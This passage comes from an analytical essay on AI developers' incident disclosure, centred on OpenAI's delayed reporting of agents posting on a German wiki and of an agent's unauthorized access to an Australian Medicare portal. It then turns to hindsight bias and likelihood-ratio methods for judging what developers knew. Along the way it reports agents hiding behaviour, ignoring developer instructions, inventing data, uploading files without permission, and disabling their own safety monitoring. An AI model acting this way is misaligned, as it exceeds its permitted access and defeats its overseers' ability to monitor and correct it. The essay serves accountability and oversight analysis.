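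They published their report on September 4. The same day, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI confirmed the episode on September 5 but did not say when it had found out, and the available evidence points to different dates.

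| Evidence | When OpenAI would have known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Activity stopped after visits linked to OpenAI, according to Nolan | By June | Something else may have ended the activity |
| Employees visited after the episode, according to Seetharaman and Satter | At some point between June and early September | The visits don't show when anyone first noticed |
| Two people told Reuters that officials had known for weeks | Probably August, possibly late July | The sources are unnamed and "weeks" is vague |
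| OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report | By September 7 | The Commission won't say when the report arrived |

The most important evidence is the visits described in Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, which reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after "people or entities" tied to known OpenAI addresses visited the site. The researchers took this to mean that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew about the agents in June and could have warned the people running the tests in which other agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

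But Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, which would also fit a discovery in August. The times of the visits should show whether any came before the agents stopped. Even if some did, the agents may have stopped suddenly for other reasons, since the moderator was deleting their pages and their tasks may have finished. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that they later found signs of agent activity both before and after the period in their original report, so if employees did step in, they don't seem to have stopped all of it.

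An employee's visit also doesn't show that a decision maker knew. An engineer might have followed a link from a transcript, seen something odd and ended the run without telling anyone, which would be an unheeded signal. The Reuters sources are better evidence on this point because they described "officials" and executives, though they didn't name any.

Retellings again make the evidence sound stronger. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters executives had pressured them to keep quiet. In the Reuters story, two people said that officials had known about the matter and kept it secret. Four people said that others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to investigate such activity more widely. Resisting an investigation differs from pressuring staff to keep quiet, although a company might do both.

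An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." This contradicts part of what the four people said, but it doesn't address whether anyone outside the legal team resisted investigation or whether officials had known for weeks. The spokesperson also complained, fairly, that OpenAI couldn't respond to a report it had not been allowed to read. Yet the spokesperson said that the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that incident report. This suggests OpenAI had already looked into the activity, though the company had analyzed some of the material the day before the story came out.

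### Publishing the type but not the event

OpenAI defended its silence by saying that it had regarded the wiki episode as misalignment similar to examples it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* calls this distinction real, because the breach had security consequences for another company, while the wiki episode looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

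This defense has some merit. A company that runs a huge number of agents can't publish every strange transcript, and one careful study of why models cheat may be more useful than a hundred reports of individual cases. OpenAI had published research on misalignment before, and on August 26 it described how agents had used a message board inside its own systems.

But someone who read all of this would still not have known that OpenAI's agents had also spent weeks writing on a stranger's website. The site's moderator could have used that information in June, if OpenAI had it by then. Other website owners could have checked their own pages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that within days of the Reuters story, the researchers had added ten more websites to their report, while OpenAI had acknowledged only the German one. Volunteers found more sites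 but couldn't trace most of them to any company.

A general account also gives readers little idea of scale. "Agents sometimes leave messages for each other" could describe one odd session, but Von Arx and her colleague Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 edits by agents on this wiki. OpenAI had therefore disclosed this kind of behavior but withheld the event itself from the public from whenever it learned of it until September 5, even if European regulators heard sooner.

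The motive is less clear. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI later described its past disclosures of misalignment as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and admitted that it had often grouped findings or held them for system cards. Staff used to this routine might have set the wiki aside for the next system card without deciding to hide it.

Routine is a weaker excuse for avoiding a direct question. Congressman Pat Ryan wrote after the Reuters story that he and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to Hugging Face, and that the company had refused to answer. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) shows that Casar called OpenAI's reply "insufficient" on September 2, two days before the story. If OpenAI officials knew about the wiki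 when they wrote that reply, their refusal to answer is the strongest sign of deliberate silence in the case. But this depends largely on how the question was worded. Someone asked about agents that had *escaped* might honestly leave out agents that misused web access they had been given.

None of the accounts describes anyone at OpenAI weighing the agents' behavior and deciding to accept it, so the case for silence is stronger than the case for an accepted risk.

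### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent, which staff had asked to research medical spending, gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It saw some non-public files, but OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The dates are better documented than in the wiki case because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* bases its timeline on them.

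The access took place early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in California. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives July 18, which must be a mistake if the released documents are right. The later date would make OpenAI look a month faster than it was.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, 83 days after the access. The security team knew about the incident for the last 29 of those days, but nothing in the published record shows that any person at OpenAI knew during the first 54.

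Most of the criticism treated these two periods as one. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long". A fair complaint about the first period is that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its agents well enough to notice, but only the second period can count as silence.

OpenAI attributed the four weeks between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It had searched billions of runs, so some checking was reasonable. But the portal still had the weakness the agent had used, and someone else could have found it during that time. The need for time to repair a hole, usually an argument for delay, was here a reason for OpenAI to write sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have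 shared preliminary findings earlier, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that it acknowledged its initial responses "fell short".

The email went to an inbox where the public can report security problems. OpenAI's policy on other people's security holes recommends something close to this, and an outside researcher who had only noticed the weakness would have done the same. But OpenAI's own agent had used the weakness to get in. Staff who followed the ordinary procedure may have missed that difference, or may have preferred a quiet channel. Still, OpenAI said in the email that its model was responsible and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, so it wasn't trying to pass the access off as somebody else's.

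Some of the later delay occurred within the Australian government. Services Australia opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on September 19. Before then, the agency had rated its impact "low", as Boeing had with its alert, and a briefing for ministers repeated the rating.

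On September 18, the agency's chief information security officer also wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The documents don't show whether OpenAI agreed. But from at least that day, an affected party wanted the breach kept quiet, so OpenAI is harder to fault for not telling the public. Albanese announced the breach on September 24.

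Less is known about Google's case. The company confirmed in September 2026 that intrusions had taken place in May. It could have learned of them at any time in between, so the gap of about four months doesn't show how long it kept quiet. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had also reported incidents months after they happened.

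To judge these companies' silence properly, outsiders would need dates they don't have. They don't know when an OpenAI employee first saw the wiki messages, when the first executive heard, or whether either happened before July 11, when the Hugging Face breach began. For Medicare, they know when the security team had made a record but not when somebody first read the agent's log. They also don't know what day Google discovered the intrusions.

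### Who had a right to be told

A developer that says nothing in public may still have met its legal duties, because the existing rules mostly require reports to governments.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Did it cover the wiki? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm | Unclear |
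| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours | No, it takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| OpenAI's own framework | The public | 6 or 12 business days, with no fixed limit for complex cases | No, OpenAI adopted it afterwards |

OpenAI has signed the EU code, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which run from the moment the company becomes aware of an incident. Nolan mentions a two-day limit for the most severe incidents and attributes the deadlines to Article 55 of the Act, but Article 55 requires only that companies report "without undue delay".

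As The Next Web points out, a dormant wiki full of agents' messages isn't clearly a cybersecurity breach or a serious harm. One outside expert who spoke to Reuters thought the agents had also tried to hack the site, which would strengthen the case for a duty to report. OpenAI disputed that, but it did send the European Commission a report about the wiki. Since the reporting deadline depends on when the company became aware, the report may well include that date, which no one else has.

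If the report reached the Commission in August, OpenAI had told a regulator about something it was keeping from the public and perhaps from Congress. If it arrived on September 6, the press may have prompted that report as well. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, but nobody can tell without knowing when the report arrived.

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophe. The clause that best fits the wiki covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The agents' advice on hiding their behavior might meet that description, but the behavior must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could reasonably argue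 that messages about cheating on tests did not. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

OpenAI had a procedure for handling incidents. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) on May 28, in the same month that the wiki activity began, to explain how it would comply with the European and Californian rules. The framework covers sorting incidents, investigating them and reporting them to outsiders. If staff put the wiki through this process, there should be a record of when they did and why they chose not to publish.

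Later American proposals fit what happened more closely. On October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling a "control incident", in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise measures their operator set to define a task or keep it under human oversight. The wiki case would probably qualify. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* also describes a Senate bill, not yet law, that would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report certain security incidents.

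### Whether OpenAI has kept its own deadlines

On September 16, eleven days after it confirmed the wiki episode, OpenAI published the six incidents mentioned earlier, along with rules for disclosing misalignment. In one incident, an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore the developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such text. In another, models in training had tried to hide mistakes and had invented missing data. In a third, a model made up a company's earnings after failing to find them. The other three involved uploading files to public websites without permission or passing messages between training tasks that were supposed to be separate.

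OpenAI warned that the six cases were individual examples and not evidence of how often models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare access was not among them, although the security team had recorded it five weeks earlier. An Australian government staffer saw the new deadlines in the press two days later and asked whether they applied to Medicare.

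They probably didn't, because the six-day limit is for simple cases and the twelve-day limit is for minor investigations. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases, particularly those affecting other organizations, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have been a complex case. An incident that harms someone outside the company can therefore take the longest to publish. Some extra time is justified because other organizations may have systems to repair, but OpenAI could still set itself a deadline for telling the affected organizations.

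The first real test came on Tuesday, October 20, when OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its internal monitoring during coding work. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates them to October 3 and October 6. Ignoring holidays, OpenAI published twelve business days after the earlier incident and ten after the later one. Both disclosures fall within the limit for minor investigations but would have missed the limit for simple cases.

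It is encouraging that OpenAI published even though the incidents made its models look bad and it didn't understand what had happened. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation". However, both incidents happened inside OpenAI, and it listed no affected outsiders, so it didn't have to wait for anyone else's repairs or lawyers. Two prompt reports about easy cases don't show how the company will handle another incident like the Medicare one.

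OpenAI also decides which deadline applies and whether to publish at all. An employee who thinks it has wrongly withheld something can appeal to senior leadership, who may have wanted it withheld. Others would have to go to a journalist or a politician. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

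Outsiders could check the deadlines only if OpenAI included in each report the date someone first flagged the incident and the date OpenAI chose the track. It would also have to publish the number of cases still waiting on the slow track, which it could do without naming the organizations involved.

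## Weighing the evidence without hindsight

An investigator already knows that the flaw turned up, so hindsight bias is likely to make the early signs look clearer than they did to the people who saw them at the time. An investigator who doesn't allow for this will too often conclude that the developer knew.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). In one experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, with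 a different outcome for each group, so three of the endings were false.

Students who hadn't read an ending gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, on average. Those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Fischhoff used four events and ran the experiment six times. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

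The students also rated each fact in the passage for relevance on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a model turned out to flatter people will notice the one message about its tone among forty about its speed.

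Fischhoff then told other students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. This barely helped. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. He also asked students to guess how people who didn't know the outcome had answered, which is close to what an investigator does when judging what a developer expected. Students who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than students who didn't.

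Hindsight also distorts memory. In 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate how likely various events were on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. An employee who says after a scandal that she saw it coming may therefore be sincere but wrong.

Other researchers have had mixed results replicating Fischhoff's work. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, though an exploratory analysis suggested a small effect. But Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that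 later studies found the bias in many other settings, including medical diagnosis and legal judgments. These results don't justify subtracting a fixed 10.8 points from every estimate or assuming that the bias is absent.

### The Duluth drawbridge

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether hindsight changes which precautions people consider reasonable. In the study, 76 Stanford undergraduates listened to half-hour recordings accompanied by slides. In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator to watch it through the winter, in case ice or debris collected underneath and caused a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring the operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

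Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before the decision. Only 6 of 25 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Others heard the same six witnesses at a trial. By then the city had decided not to hire an operator, and a flood had damaged a bakery after a barge and ice jammed under the bridge. The judge told these students to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but 15 of 26 (58%) found the city liable.

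Another group heard the trial with an added warning about hindsight, in which the judge asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference, and 14 of 25 (56%) still found the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that in earlier studies where this technique had worked, participants had to give reasons for other outcomes or list facts supporting them, so merely asking people to imagine alternatives may not be enough.

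A trial is also more about blame than a planning meeting is, which could explain part of the gap. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge this but think hindsight was the main cause, because the students at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

Learning from an outcome is sometimes reasonable, though. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticizes courts for failing to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence of how risky a decision was. Suppose Duluth's planners had thought the yearly chance of a flood was equally likely to be 5% or 15%, for an average estimate of 10%. A flood in the first winter is three times as likely if the true chance is 15% as it is if the true chance is 5%, so a flood that winter should raise their average estimate to 12.5%.

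If outsiders find a flaw in one of every five ordinary conversations with an AI model, a developer that tested ordinary conversations probably saw it too. This is a legitimate inference from the outcome, but a death or scandal the flaw later led to is not evidence that the developer knew, unless the severity of the harm also made the flaw easier to notice beforehand.

### Pearl Harbor and Challenger

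Before Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. In late September, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide the harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. Anyone reading that request today will see preparations for an air raid.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, explained in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) why the attack was harder to foresee than it seems in hindsight. The book strongly influenced Fischhoff's dissertation on hindsight, as he writes in *Hindsight bias*. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other intelligence suggested that Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert. Wohlstetter called this conflicting information "noise".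 The publisher's page, Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, adds that the useful pieces were scattered across several agencies.

The harbor request was also one of many similar messages. According to a memo in the files of the CIA (1946), many intercepted messages were about spying by Japanese consular staff, particularly on the movements of American ships and the state of military bases. An investigator who reads only the harbor request can't tell how unusual it was.

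Dates can mislead too. In another cable, the consul wrote that there was probably "considerable opportunity left for a surprise attack" on Pearl Harbor and nearby airfields. The Americans intercepted the cable on December 6, but naval intelligence did not translate it until December 8, according to UNC Libraries. Someone who saw only the date of interception would think the navy had read a warning the day before the attack.

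Noise isn't a complete defense. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, argue that American analysts misread an important clue before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the radio silence of the Japanese fleet, and that careful use of probabilities might have helped. But they built their model long after the attack, when everyone knew which silence had mattered. Even if they are right that analysts could have worked out more from the clue, that doesn't show that anyone did.

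In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a conclusion similar to Wohlstetter's. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Seals had come back damaged from earlier flights, and engineers had written memos about them. Vaughan found that engineers and managers had repeatedly studied the damage and judged it acceptable. Many flights came back with undamaged seals, and each safe return made the damage on the others seem more normal.

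Together with the flight reviews from the same period, those memos show that people knew about the damage but misjudged how dangerous it was. On the scales used earlier, they had accepted a known flaw but were wrong about its severity. Read alone, one of the memos could look like proof that NASA knowingly risked a disaster.

There is stronger evidence from the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that it was too cold to launch, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. This warning was specific and reached people who could have stopped the launch. Yet the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials who made the final decision had not heard about it.

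The commission also found that the people debating the launch had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that damage was much more common in the cold. All four flights with seals at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. Leaving out uneventful cases can therefore hide a real danger as well as make an ordinary warning look special.

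### Updating with likelihood ratios

An investigator can allow for the number of ordinary warnings by using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the developer knew than if it did not. The investigator starts with a probability that the developer knew, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by the ratio for each piece of evidence.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company releases a coding assistant, and users find that it falsely reports that tests passed. The investigator wants to know whether the decision makers had specific knowledge of this at release. Before looking at the evidence, she thinks there is a 25% chance that they did. That makes the odds 25 to 75, or 1 to 3 (about 0.33).

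She finds three pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Probability if they knew | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance that they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.33 | 25% |
| The system card mentions the category of false reports | 0.96 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 29% |
| A tester sent a general warning about honesty | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.8 | 44% |
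| The company quickly withdrew the assistant | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 29% |

The system card barely matters, because most developers mention false reports whether or not they have seen any. The warning is stronger evidence, but testers often send general warnings about flaws that the decision makers never learn of. The rapid rollback suggests that the decision makers didn't know, since people surprised by a flaw are more likely to pull a release than people who knowingly accepted it. The final odds of 0.4 to 1 give a probability of about 29% (0.4 divided by 1.4).

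The result depends heavily on the 0.45. Suppose she had assumed that a company whose decision makers didn't know about a flaw would have such a warning on file only one time in ten. The warning's ratio would rise from 2 to 9, the final odds would be 1.8, and the probability that they knew would be about 64%. She would have concluded from the same documents that the decision makers probably knew, rather than that they probably didn't.

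People make this mistake when they find an alarming message and don't ask how many others there were. The employee emails at OpenAI are also hard to weigh for this reason, since outsiders don't know how many similar warnings its executives received.

In Fischhoff's experiment, hearing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. The tester's warning has the same effect on the odds here. If hindsight also doubled the investigator's final odds, her answer would rise from 29% to 44% without any new evidence.

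Suppose the investigator has reached 29% with the original numbers, then finds a message that a tester sent to the head of product two weeks before launch: "It told me all twelve tests passed. Five had failed." She puts the chance of finding a message like this at 0.5 if the decision makers knew, since they might have learned of the flaw in a meeting instead. If they did not know, she puts it at only 0.02, because the head of product would have had to overlook or misunderstand a very clear message. The ratio of these chances is 25, which raises the odds that they knew from 0.4 to 10, a probability of about 91%.

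One precise message has therefore shifted the estimate far more than the card and the general warning combined. Before she found it, there was a 71% chance that the decision makers did not know, but someone else could still have known. A tester had already sent a warning about honesty, and if that tester had seen the assistant misreport tests, the warning could have been an unheeded signal.

### When two sources are really one

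An investigator can multiply these ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose that, before finding the message, she reads two newspaper articles reporting that the head of product had heard about the false reports before launch. She thinks each article is four times as likely if the decision makers knew as if they didn't. Counting one article raises her estimate from 29% to 62%, and counting both raises it to 86%.

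But if both reporters relied on the same employee and he was mistaken, both articles are wrong. Once the investigator has read one of them, she learns almost nothing new from the other, so its ratio should be close to 1 and her answer should stay near 62%. She should give the second article more weight if its reporter also checked the story, for example by seeing notes from the meeting.

In their model, Blum and Paté-Cornell treat the reliability of each source as a separate unknown and allow one source to produce several signals. Doubt about a source then reduces the weight of every signal from it.

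Newspapers often can't name their sources, so readers have to look for signs that two articles share one, such as the same unusual detail or the same mistake. The two failed replications of Fischhoff's work may also overlap. Both looked at depressive symptoms as well as hindsight, and FORRT quotes a sentence from the 2024 study that is almost identical to one in the abstract by Seda and colleagues. If the two reports describe the same participants, the record is one success and one failure.

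Company documents can overlap too. If the same tester sent the general warning and wrote the passage in the system card, the two documents may reflect a single observation.

### Reporting a range or "undetermined"

The starting figure of 25% is also a guess. Ideally, it would come from a count of similar cases in which the internal records eventually became public, but few such cases exist. The investigator should therefore try other starting figures and see whether her conclusion changes.

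| Starting chance that they knew | After the card, the general warning and the rollback | After the precise message as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 77% |
| 25% | 29% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 97% |

Without the precise message, the probability that the decision makers knew could be from 12% to 55%, depending on an assumption she can't defend very well. She should report that range and call the case "undetermined". With the message, even a starting estimate of 10% rises to 77%, so she can reasonably write that the decision makers probably knew.

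She should also test the 0.02, which is now the figure that matters most. Perhaps the head of product got 300 messages a day and opened few of them. If the chance of finding the message when the decision makers did not know was 0.1 instead, the message's ratio would fall from 25 to 5. The skeptic who started at 10% would then end at 40%, and someone who started at 25% would end at 67%. A record showing that the head of product had opened or answered the message would do more to settle whether the decision makers knew than ten more general warnings.

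"Undetermined" means reasonable people can still reach different answers from the available evidence. It doesn't mean the chance is 50% or that the company has been cleared. A useful report would also name the record that could change that finding, so that a court or journalist knows what to ask for.

One objection is that the numbers make guesswork look scientific. An investigator who already has a verdict in mind can adjust the ratios until she gets it. To make this harder, she should write down each ratio and her reason for it before multiplying. The ratios are still guesses, but writing them down shows where people disagree. If one reader thinks the general warning deserves a ratio of 2 and another thinks it deserves 9, they can look for evidence of how common such warnings are.

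### Safeguards when reading the documents

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked in the past might reduce it. Helping investigators do this means changing what they read and the order in which they read it.

The best safeguard is to hide the outcome from the person who labels each document by the warnings it contains and how specific they are. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal to divide trials into two parts, so that jurors could judge a precaution before learning what happened. They doubt that a court could keep jurors from realizing there had been an accident. Hiding the outcome is easier for an investigator, who can give the documents to someone who has never heard of the case.

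Suppose she is investigating a model that turned out to flatter its users. She could give the coder every message from the release channel in the month before launch, including complaints about speed, cost, refusals and invented facts. The coder would see the original dates but nothing written after the launch, and would not know which complaint later became a scandal. For each message, he would write down what problem it described, how serious it sounded and what else it might have meant. Writing out the other meanings matters because the Duluth students didn't improve when the judge only asked them to imagine alternatives.

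The investigator knows the outcome, so she shouldn't pick the messages by hand. Taking everything from one channel over a fixed period is safer than searching for "flattery", which would leave out most of the unrelated messages. She may not be able to find a coder who doesn't recognize a famous case. In that case, she can mix in documents from other releases, though a coder who guesses the answer should say so.

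She should also check how often the files warn about flaws that never appeared. Suppose she lists 20 flaws that people could have worried about before the release but that nobody has since found in the model. If the files contain a general warning about nine of them, she has a basis for the 0.45 in the example. But with only 20 flaws, the true rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 66%, which would put the final answer between about 21% and 41%.

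Even that range may be too narrow. Real flaws give testers more to complain about than imaginary ones, so they probably draw more warnings, even when the decision makers never hear of them. The sample may therefore make the general warning look like stronger evidence than it is. Some flaws on her list may also be real but undiscovered. The count requires the company's full files, so outsiders working from leaks usually can't do it.

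Finally, two people should classify each case separately, using the same written definitions, before they compare answers. If one calls a case "known" and the other calls it an "unheeded signal", they may disagree about whether an executive understood an email. They should explain that disagreement in the report instead of choosing a compromise label.

Two coders can agree often by chance if they both give most messages the same label. If each labels 90% of messages "not a warning", they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Suppose they actually agree on 91%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides their agreement above chance (0.91 − 0.82 = 0.09) by the maximum possible agreement above chance (1 − 0.82 = 0.18). The result is 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

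A second coder won't remove hindsight bias if both coders know the outcome. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing an outcome raised the average estimate of its likelihood every time, so two coders who know about a scandal may agree because they share a bias. If only one person can classify the behavior without knowing the outcome, that person should classify it first, and the investigator should keep that classification on record even if she later disagrees.

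## What the answer does to claims about developers' optimism

Two people can agree on how to classify a flaw and still disagree about whether the developer was too optimistic. An accuser trying to prove unrealistic optimism has to show both what the developer's staff had seen and what they expected.

### What each state of knowledge implies

An unanticipated flaw may be a sign of optimism, but developers with accurate expectations get surprises too. Suppose a release team tests a model for 40 flaws, finds none of them, and gives each a 5% chance of turning up anyway. The team should expect outsiders to find two. If they do, each flaw will look like a failure of foresight, even though the total matches the forecast. If they find eight, the team was probably too optimistic. If the 5% estimates were accurate, eight or more flaws would turn up by chance less than once in 1,000 times. That figure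 assumes the flaws are independent, and eight flaws with a single cause in training would be weaker evidence of optimism.

A flaw that nobody tested for is harder to interpret because people skip tests for different reasons. One team may skip a test out of complacency, because everybody assumes the model will pass. Another may have time for only 20 of 60 possible tests, so it runs the ones it considers most important and worries about the rest. Both teams left tests undone, so an investigator needs to know what the staff expected the skipped tests to show.

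FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it didn't announce the April 2025 update because it expected "a fairly subtle update". OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It described its expectation only afterwards, but the lack of an announcement is consistent with it. This is better evidence of complacency than the lack of a launch test for sycophancy, which doesn't by itself prove complacency.

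When a signal went unheeded, the decision makers may have been optimistic even though the person who saw the flaw was not. They may also have trusted the company's reporting system too much. Executives who assume that bad news will always reach them will take silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

If the decision makers knew about a flaw, they may still have been optimistic about its severity, as NASA's managers were about Challenger's seals. Or they may have judged the harm correctly and gone ahead because other people would bear most of it. Suppose fixing a flaw would cost a company $2 million, and leaving it in would do $10 million of damage, of which the company would pay $1 million. The company would save $1 million by releasing the model as it is, so its executives could choose to do that even if their forecasts were accurate.

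Competition can have a similar effect. An executive who thinks a model is dangerous may release it because a rival is about to launch a similar one, and she believes a delay would lose customers without protecting anyone. She may be wrong to release it, but she isn't optimistic about the model. If Gretchen Krueger is right that people at OpenAI foresaw some of the harm to users, that is evidence against optimism, at least among those people.

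A company's decision to withhold a flaw is poor evidence of what anyone there believed, because it only shows what the company told others. Staff may leave a flaw out of a system card because they think it is trivial, or because they think it would horrify customers. Unless one of these reasons is much more common than the other, the omission is about as likely whether staff were optimistic or worried. Cheerful public statements are also poor evidence, and so are gloomy ones, since a warning that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise it.

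Critics sometimes accuse a developer both of naive optimism and of hiding what it knew. Evidence for one accusation usually weakens the other, but both can be true if the executives were optimistic and their staff weren't, or if everyone knew about the flaw but thought it was rare.

### What psychologists have measured

The term "unrealistic optimism" comes from psychology. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events, such as living past 80, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as having a heart attack before 40. This looks like a bias, because a group's chances can't on average be better than the group's average.

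However, people with no bias can produce the same result. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, describe an imaginary group in which six in every 100 people will get lung cancer and everyone knows their own future. Asked to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 to +3, those six answer +3. The other 94, knowing they are safe, answer a modest −1. The group's average is −0.76, which a researcher using Weinstein's method would read as optimism. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for this and similar problems, and found no remaining optimism.

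Kruger and Burrus, in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found that how people compared their chances with the average person's depended more on how common an event was than on whether it was good or bad. In their first study, 50 students tended to rate themselves more likely than average to experience common events and less likely to experience rare ones, even when the rare events were desirable. They seemed to focus on their own chances and forget that the events were also common or rare for everyone else. But some optimism remained for both kinds of event when the students estimated their own chances and the average person's separately. Weinstein's well-known result may therefore be partly real, but it is less secure than its reputation suggests.

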